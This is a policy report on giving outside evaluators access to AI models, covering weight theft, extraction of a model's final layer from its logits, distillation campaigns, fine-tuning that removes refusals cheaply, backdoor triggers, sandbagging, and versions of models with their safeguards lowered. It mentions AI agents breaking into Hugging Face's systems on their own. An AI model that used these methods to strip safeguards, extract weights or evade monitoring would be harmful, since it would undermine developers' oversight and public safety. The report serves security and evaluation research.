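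METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it depends on developers for access, so it has to stay on good terms with them. It admits that this affected the Frontier Risk Report, where it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, its staff were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

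Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and by its own account some of its people have strong social ties to company employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside. The comparison with auditing seems right, but such a rule would also exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. Benton's move shows the difficulty, since the years at Anthropic supplied both the expertise and the ties.

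Cotra proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check the evaluators' judgement and spot the overly friendly ones. Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right word for most of this work, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or refute. On that view, outsiders should spend less effort on approving a developer's safety argument and more on producing new evidence. The Hugging Face report comes closer to this than the October review does, because it includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning and a description of the methods, which readers can use to challenge its conclusions.

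### What would show that outside access improves decisions?

Some signs suggest that developers respond to outside review. Anthropic sent METR a revised version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 during the review, and METR (2026) published its assessments of both versions. The same thing happened with a later report, when METR (2026) issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public text to match. Revising a report doesn't necessarily change how a company operates. OpenAI says it has fixed the production flaws that outside researchers found in its monitoring of internal agents, but METR has not checked the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

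A better record would start with the developer's own estimate of the risk and what it planned to do, written down before the outside evaluators report, so that readers could later see what had changed. The evaluators would then list what they saw, how long they had, what they asked for and didn't get, and where they disagreed. The developer would state what it did in response, and someone else would check that the fix worked.

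The record would also have to include reviews that changed nothing and reviews that a company abandoned. METR's four-company pilot let participants withdraw silently. If that became normal, the published cases would make outside review look smoother than it is.

Even a complete record would not show whether problems were found because the reviewers were outsiders or because someone took a second look. Another team inside Anthropic might have found the company's fourth incident if it had asked for the same transcripts. Developers could test this by planting known faults in a model or its monitoring, much as Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging, and giving an internal team and an outside team the same data and number of days. If the outsiders caught more, they would be adding skill or new methods. If both teams caught the same faults but the internal team played them down in its report,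 the gain would come from independence, and deeper access for the outsiders would add little to it.

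## Can access for researchers lead to a model being stolen or copied?

Giving outside researchers access to a model could lead to it being stolen or copied in three main ways. Someone could copy the weights file, work out some of the weights from the numbers the model returns, or train another model to imitate its answers. People often call all three theft, but they require different kinds of access, and a control that stops one may not stop another.

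### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a link to the files on the 4chan forum. Copies spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* called this the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

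None of these accounts describes a break-in at Meta. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure rather than theft. That fits Meta's role, but whoever posted the link presumably did so deliberately.

Vetting is less able to prevent a leak as more people hold a copy of the model. Suppose each approved researcher has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. With ten researchers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 500, it is more than 99%.

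In a June 2023 letter, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered an API or a sandbox on its own systems instead. They also acknowledged that having the full model allows research that closed systems do not readily support. That was a fair description of the choice in 2023, when the research APIs that might have offered a compromise barely existed.

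### Other ways to take the weights

A thief does not need an approved researcher's help to steal a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to attack a developer. These range from stolen passwords and bribed staff to armed break-ins, and attackers have already used most of them against real targets. One tool, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, costs $180.

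Giving outsiders access makes several of these attacks easier. An attacker could steal an evaluator's password, compromise a supplier that holds sensitive information, or look for a second copy of the weights in a less secure place. Hurel and colleagues add that an evaluator's account might stay open after the work ends.

RAND also defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

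| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One protection it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, with copies monitored |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
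| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

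A model is only as secure as its least protected copy. If a developer at SL4 sends the weights to a university at SL1, a thief can attack the university instead. This is a strong argument against sending out the weights of a dangerous model, even to trusted researchers.

The levels do not rule out deep study on the developer's own servers. RAND points out that most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted read access to the whole file, so developers can provide access through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. However, at SL3 the code that touches the weights should allow only simple forms of access. Many researchers want to run complicated experiments of their own design, and each function added to support them gives an attacker another place to look for a flaw.

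The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which would leave little room for outside researchers. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that more restrictive interfaces can ease this conflict.

### Why limits on outgoing data help

Frontier models are enormous files, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the hardware lets only one gigabyte a day leave the system, the same copy takes

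1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days

or nearly three years. By then the developer may have found the intruder, and the model will probably be out of date.

The limit on network traffic has to apply to all users combined, because ten accomplices who each took a gigabyte a day could copy a 1,000-gigabyte model in 100 days. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve that time, though it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

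RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How much a limit disrupts research depends largely on what the researcher is doing. Someone who reads a million tokens of answers a day receives about four megabytes of text, far below the limit, but a researcher downloading raw activations would reach it almost at once. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, one token produces about 1.3 megabytes. A gigabyte would cover around 760 tokens, or a page or two of text.

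That researcher could still analyse the activations on the developer's servers and take away only the results. The limit would protect a model much better in a closed research environment than in a busy public service, which may send out many gigabytes of ordinary answers every day and so needs a much higher limit.

### Working out weights from a model's outputs

A researcher without access to a model's weights can still learn something about them from token probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed this on commercial models.

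Their method relies on the last step of the computation. The model ends with a list of activations, x, whose length is called the hidden width. It multiplies that list by one last table of weights, W, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wx

Suppose a model has a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each output contains three logits, which can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. The model computes all three logits from only two numbers, so every point lies on the same plane. An outsider who plots enough points can see the plane and conclude that the hidden width is two. W determines the plane's tilt, so the tilt also reveals something about W.

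Real models work the same way with more dimensions. The largest LLaMA model has a hidden width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each output is a list of 32,000 logits, but all the possible lists lie in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Once an outsider has collected 8,192 sufficiently different lists, every new one is a weighted sum of those. The outsider can therefore find the hidden width by counting how many lists it takes to reach that point. The same lists reveal W up to an unknown change of coordinates, which can't be determined from outputs alone.

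Some commercial APIs returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could use those two features to reconstruct the logits that the APIs did not show. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. They also found the hidden widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that extracting the final layers of those two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

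OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence is to stop users from combining the two features, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A stricter defence is to remove the ability to adjust scores, but researchers use it to control what a model writes. Here the developer's security conflicts with researchers' needs, though over a fairly minor tool.

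The attack recovers very little of a large model. In the largest LLaMA, the final layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the steps between them are not simple multiplications. They also knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had taken. A research API that returns logits could therefore reveal one or two trade secrets, but on this evidence it would not give away a working model.

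Access to activations is more serious, as Bucknall and Trager warned. Much of each layer also consists of multiplying activations by a table of weights. A researcher who sees the numbers going into and coming out of one of these multiplications has simultaneous equations in which only the weights are unknown. For a square table 8,192 wide, 8,192 sufficiently different examples are enough in principle to solve for all 67 million weights, though rounding errors would make the answer approximate.

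To copy the whole model, a thief would have to repeat this for every table in every layer, then get out a result about as large as the original file. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects against reconstruction as well as direct copying. How many activations a researcher may take away, and how much data calculated from them, matters more than whether the researcher may read them.

### Distillation needs only answers

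Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up the same abilities. This involves sending the original model many prompts, saving its answers and using them as training examples. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A rival that does this without permission doesn't get the original model's weights and still needs its own model and chips, but it can save much of the cost of developing the abilities independently.

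In early 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged abuse of its API, not a break-in.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures a year later. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

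Anthropic reported a larger case in June 2026, when it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September it was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two counts may overlap. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or at most about 860 each on average. A limit on each account would have to be quite low to stop that, and the operators could open more accounts.

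In the same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). By then, American security agencies had named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

The accused companies' defenders object to calling this theft. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely used industry technique and says the accusations are meant to hold China back. Fortune (2026) also treated the line between theft and standard practice as disputed. Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't address the accusation that the companies used fake accounts to get round a ban.

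It is harder to say how much the copying achieved. Anthropic made the attributions itself, from evidence such as internet addresses and account data, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the rival's model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

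For researcher access, how these campaigns worked matters more than the uncertainty about their benefit. All of them allegedly used the kind of access that ordinary customers buy. Limits on outgoing data would barely affect them, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 0.6 gigabytes, less than one day's allowance in the earlier example.

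### Which access opens which route?

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when an evaluator can read a model's internals and medium when the evaluator can only send queries. These ratings are rough judgements informed by expert workshops. They also count distillation as theft, which is why plain queries rank as high as they do. With the routes separated, the pattern looks different:

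| Access | Copying the weights file | Inferring weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | No | No practical method known | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | No | No practical method known | Yes, with better training material |
| Token probabilities | No | Hidden width and final layer, if the API allows it | Yes, with more information per answer |
| Fine-tuning through an API | No | No practical method known | Yes, as with prompting |
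| Activations, on the developer's servers | Only by breaking through the interface | Possibly most of the model, if enough data can leave | Yes |
| A copy of the weights | Yes | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

Evaluators often request token probabilities and the raw chain of thought. These would make distillation somewhat easier, because they give a copier more to train on than the answer alone. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

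A developer can't easily spot a dishonest evaluator by token volume alone. The outside investigators at OpenAI worked through agent transcripts probably totalling more than a billion tokens, several times the 150 million in the DeepSeek example. So the developer has to rely more on knowing who the evaluators are and controlling what they keep. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that forbid evaluators from logging data in ways that would allow distillation. Such a contract is more effective against a named organisation with a reputation to lose than against thousands of fake customers.

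Embedded evaluators create a different risk, because they may learn how a developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to the report on weights, lists 44 ways that this know-how could leak and proposes five matching security levels. Some ideas are small enough to pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen, so limits on outgoing data would not stop them from leaking. RAND concludes that know-how is harder to protect than weights. A developer may therefore worry less about an evaluator who reads activations through a well-designed interface than about one who sits in on its research meetings.

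Research programmes can also help copiers who do no research. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its schemes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has since tightened its identity checks, which address this weakness. Denying genuine researchers access to a model's activations would not have kept the impostors out, because they needed only an ordinary account.

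## What happens to a model's safeguards when outsiders can fine-tune it?

A small amount of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, so an outsider with fine-tuning access can misuse the model even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. But honest evaluators want the same access, because it lets them measure how dangerous the model would be without its refusals.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

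A language model learns most of what it knows, including dangerous facts, from an enormous body of text early in training. Refusal training comes later and changes how the model responds to certain requests, but it leaves most of the knowledge in place.

Suppose that a harmful request arrives and only two opening words are likely: "Sorry", with a logit of 6, and "Sure", with a logit of 1. The softmax gives "Sure" a probability of

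1 / (1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.7%

Someone then fine-tunes the model on examples of compliance, which lowers the score for "Sorry" to 2 and raises the score for "Sure" to 5. The probability of "Sure" is now about 95%. The training only had to stop the model from refusing to use information it already had about the subject of the request. A real refusal depends on more than one word, but the principle is the same.

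Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning protects the refusals. In symbols, fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a prompt from the new data and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. The sum covers only the new examples. If the model can fit them better by refusing less, training will push it that way, whether or not anyone intended it.

### The first attacks

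In late 2023, three teams measured how cheaply fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public API. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the stronger GPT-4 in a test arranged with OpenAI. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of refusal training.) Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on a single GPU.

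| Model | Training examples | Cost | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The GPT-3.5 figures count only answers that an AI judge gave the highest score for harm, while the Llama figures count every answer that was not a refusal. The costs also differ, since the 20 cents covers only training, whereas most of the GPT-4 estimate was for writing and checking the examples and about $63 was for training.

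The attacks did little damage to the models' general abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4 went from 82.0% to 81.3% and Llama from 62% to 63%. The loss of safeguards also extended beyond the training examples. The tuned GPT-4 answered ten of 16 harder requests written by Zhan and colleagues straight away.

Lermen's team kept the cost down with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer would normally multiply its input x by a table of weights W, it now computes

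y = Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. If W is a square table 8,192 wide, it has about 67 million weights. With a rank of 8, which means that A and B are each only eight numbers wide on their short side, the two together have 131,072, or 0.2% as many.

The cost of removing safeguards fell further within a year. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for less than $2.50. This produced an add-on file small enough to share easily, so once one person had made it, anyone else with the model could use it.

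More recent evidence does not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests on frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in which one family of attacks achieved near-perfect harmfulness scores on almost every model. It also describes how fine-tuning services report the model's training loss to customers, and how attackers can use those numbers to design better attacks on the model's prompts.

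### Damage without an attacker

A customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. When Qi's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A second harmless collection, Dolly, raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. The model may have partly lost its refusal training, or training on helpful answers may have made it more likely to comply with any request. A school that fine-tuned a model as a tutor would have little reason to check for this kind of damage.

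The side effects of fine-tuning can go beyond lost refusals. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with deliberate security holes, may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. It also reports that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict which questions would go wrong afterwards. That would be useful to anyone checking a tuned model, but fine-tuning customers do not get access to the activations.

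Fine-tuning also makes safety testing less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used during training. It found inconsistent safety results, so a tuned model that passes a safety test once may not pass it again.

### How well have the defences held?

Providers can first try to stop an attack by screening the training data, but early screening was poor. Qi's team submitted 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which flagged none of them. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 21 of the 100 answers. GPT-4, when told to judge the examples against the usage policies, flagged all 100. Much better screening was therefore already possible in 2023, at least against attackers who didn't try to disguise their data.

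Stricter screening can block many legitimate jobs, though. Suppose one training job in 10,000 is an attack, and the screen wrongly flags 1% of legitimate jobs. Even if it catches every attack, it will block about 100 legitimate jobs for each attack. The company also has to inspect data that customers may consider private.

OpenAI added filters after Zhan's team reported its results, but the team's training examples still got through when the paper came out. Attackers can also design data that passes filters but still weakens refusals, and filters have nothing to find in data as harmless as Alpaca. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a more thorough check by an AI agent that can investigate with tools, and considers how attackers might adapt to it.

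Developers that run the training on their own servers can mix in examples of good refusals. In Qi's tests, adding 100 of these to 100 harmful examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safe examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further.

A provider can also test the tuned model before anyone can use it. On its cloud service, Microsoft stops a fine-tuning job if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, then tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Testing should catch most accidental damage, but it is weaker against a deliberate attacker, because a model can behave well in a test and badly in response to a secret trigger. Qi's team built a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary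 test requests and 63.3% of requests containing the trigger.

Fine-tuning a model does not change the filters outside it, so an output filter can block a dangerous answer however the model came to write it. But the harmful answers in Qi's experiment came back through OpenAI's API, so whatever filters OpenAI then had in place did not stop them. A filter's protection depends on how well it recognises harm, and when it fails, the tuned model's own refusals no longer provide a backup.

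None of these measures works on a downloaded model, because whoever holds it can skip them all. Tamper-resistant training tries to solve this by making the weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models with such protection still contained the harmful knowledge, and that two simple attacks could extract it without fine-tuning. The defences had concentrated on fine-tuning and did not stop easier attacks. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the method that resisted fine-tuning often left the model unable to write fluently.

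Companies have not widely adopted tamper-resistant safeguards. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers. Seven had released open-weight models, and the institute listed no such safeguards for any of them.

### Attacking a model to measure it

OpenAI used harmful fine-tuning in its own research before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The company could not recall the model after release and expected someone to remove its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to do the worst that an attacker could do. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

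The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This produced a helpful-only version that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They then trained the model further in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles in which it had to break into a system.

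On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the harmful fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts.

The full results were less alarming. The tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the rest. In four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a leading DeepSeek open-weight model with web browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

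The extra training made no clear difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network break-ins without hints.

OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The company had an obvious interest in a reassuring result, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. However, they did not give rival open models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look worse than its rivals. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models, because a series of small additions could still produce a dangerous model.

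The hacking results were soon out of date, because less than a year later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own. But the method is still useful, and because the weights are public, outsiders with enough money can repeat the study and try to prove OpenAI wrong.

Outside evaluators can't measure how dangerous fine-tuning could make a closed model unless its developer helps. They would need access to reinforcement learning on the model, a large computing budget and an exemption from the data screens, which should reject the examples this test requires. While the weights are secure, a developer could fairly object that no customer could make the model this dangerous. If someone stole the weights, the worst-case figure would become the relevant one.

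### Copies that a developer can switch off

Customers who fine-tune a closed model normally cannot download the tuned model. AWS's announcement *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) says that Amazon trains a private copy of the model for each customer. Microsoft says that customers of one of its hosted services can use or delete their tuned models but cannot download them.

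People disagree about how much safer closed models are than open ones when customers can fine-tune them. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, argued that the two are much closer in risk than policymakers assume. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, put more weight on the control a company keeps over a model it hosts, including the power to update its safeguards.

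Stanford's argument holds for the content a tuned model will produce, since the attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked about as well as the one on Llama. But Toh and Jain are right that hosting limits how long the damage can continue and how far it can spread. A tuned copy of GPT-4 stays on OpenAI's servers under one account, whereas people can keep sharing a tuned copy of Llama indefinitely.

Toh and Jain go too far when they call an attack through a fine-tuning service detectable. Qi's attack did not trigger OpenAI's safeguards, and the company learned of it because the researchers reported it. A developer can only shut down misuse it has noticed, and it can't take back answers the attacker has already saved.

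### What customers can buy

Developers already sell fine-tuning, but mostly on their smaller or older models. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Google is less restrictive. A year ago it offered fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship, and on November 20, 2026 it opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gemini 3.8 Flash is recent, but it is not from Google's newest family, Gemini 4.

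According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers can train OpenAI's o4-mini with rewards they design, while GPT-5 is available by invitation. Customers request an invitation through their Microsoft account team, so a sales relationship is already a possible route to a stronger model.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning programme. Since May 7, 2026 it has turned away organisations that had not fine-tuned before, and in July it also excluded those that had not recently used a tuned model. On January 6, 2027 the remaining customers will lose access to new training. They can keep using their tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on January 14. A researcher who published results on a tuned GPT-4.1 would then be unable to check them.

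These services could technically support some of the most useful tests outside evaluators want to run. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples, and Taylor and colleagues needed only one correct worked example to expose a model that was hiding its abilities. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 reward functions, including ones that run the customer's own code. Developers have sold fine-tuning to outsiders for years, so they can hardly claim that no form of it can be provided safely.

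Developers have a better reason to be careful with their strongest models. A tuned version of Claude 3 Haiku can't do as much harm as a tuned version of the latest Claude, so a company can sell fine-tuning for the first and restrict it for the second without being inconsistent. But evaluators most need to test the strongest models, and much of the fear about misuse is about unknown customers. A developer could offer fine-tuning on a new model to a few named evaluators, keep the tuned copies on its own servers and delete them when the work ends. That would be less risky than opening the same service to the public.

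Research has also benefited from outsiders' ability to fine-tune models as ordinary customers. Qi's team did not need OpenAI's approval to discover that 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning could undo most of a model's refusals. From January 6, outsiders will no longer be able to run such experiments through OpenAI's own self-service programme.

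## Should evaluators get versions of a model without safety training?

An evaluator measuring how dangerous a model could be usually needs a version that doesn't refuse, at least on the subject of the test. Fine-tuning can produce one, but many developers already have such a version for their own tests, and giving a few evaluators access to it is simpler than having each of them remove the refusals again. Criminals would also prefer this version, so the case for sharing it depends on how much refusals distort a test and how safely outsiders can run the test.

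### How a refusal hides an ability

Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 hazardous tasks but refuses 80 of the 100. If its refusals have nothing to do with its ability, it answers 20 tasks and solves 70% of those, for a score of

0.70 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.14

or 14%. An evaluator who counts the refusals can divide the 14 solved tasks by the 20 answered and get back to 70%. But this correction works only if the answered tasks are typical, and a model may refuse the most openly dangerous ones, which could be harder or easier than the rest. All the evaluator really knows is that the model solved 14 tasks, failed six and left 80 untested. Its true ability could be anywhere from 14% to 94%.

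Safeguards have distorted benchmark scores by large amounts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's filters kept many of the questions from reaching the model. When an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead, the score was 93.18%, which put Fable 5 in second place. When Vals AI counted them as failures, the score was 55.56%, which put it in 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because both depend on how the blocked questions were handled.

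The second figure does provide some information about the product that customers get. Testing a protected model measures how much help a user can get while the safeguards work, whereas testing the unprotected model measures what someone could do if the safeguards failed, whether through theft, fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round them). In the example above, a jailbreak that cut refusals from 80% to 20% would raise the score from 14% to 56% without making the model any more capable.

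OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about capability from claims about safeguards in much the same way, and recommends that evaluators report how many of their samples were compromised by refusals. Testing the safeguards requires having them switched on. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked outside assessors for this kind of test in September. An evaluator assessing both dangerous capabilities and safeguards therefore needs two versions of the model.

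### Three ways to lower the safeguards

Developers can lower a model's safeguards in three ways, which public announcements often blur together.

| Arrangement | Refusal training | Filters outside the model | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Absent or undone | On or off, as the developer chooses | Measuring what the model can do |
| Filters switched off | Still in place | Off for some or all subjects | Measuring, with some refusals left |
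| Exemption for a verified user | Usually still in place | Looser in approved subjects | Doing legitimate work |

The developer trains a helpful-only version separately from the released model, so its weights are different and its abilities may differ slightly. The other two arrangements can use the same weights as the released model.

Claude Mythos 5.1 could be mistaken for a helpful-only model, because one passage of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as having no safeguards. According to the same document, it has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, but looser safeguards in biology and, soon, hacking for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and that it used a separate helpful-only variant to test how well the model could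 run online influence campaigns.

### What evaluators have received

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 shows that switching off the filters can be enough for question-and-answer tests. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week with two pre-release versions of the model. OpenAI turned off the biology filter on its API but left the refusal training in place, which caused few problems on these tests. The newer version scored 52.0% on 322 questions about practical virology without refusing any, and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. On a test of rare expert knowledge it refused 4.9% of the questions, which could have changed its score by five percentage points at most.

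Refusals caused much more trouble on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an AI agent plans and carries out protein design with specialist biology software. GPT-5.5 often refused most of these tasks, and SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the remaining runs. In the planning task, the model said it was refusing in every run, but often went on to offer an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. Scoring every refusal as zero would have missed this help, and excluding refusals would have left no planning runs to score.

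SecureBio could not fully assess the safeguards either. It tested the model with the filter off, so it could not tell how often the released product would refuse. A comparison with GPT-5.4, which it had tested with filters on, was inconclusive.

OpenAI had removed more of the protection in earlier tests. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model's advice would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Organisations testing for biological and hacking risks also got versions with and without safety mitigations. An expert's estimate of what a novice could do is weaker evidence than a trial with novices, but the experts would have had little to judge if the model had refused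 their scenarios.

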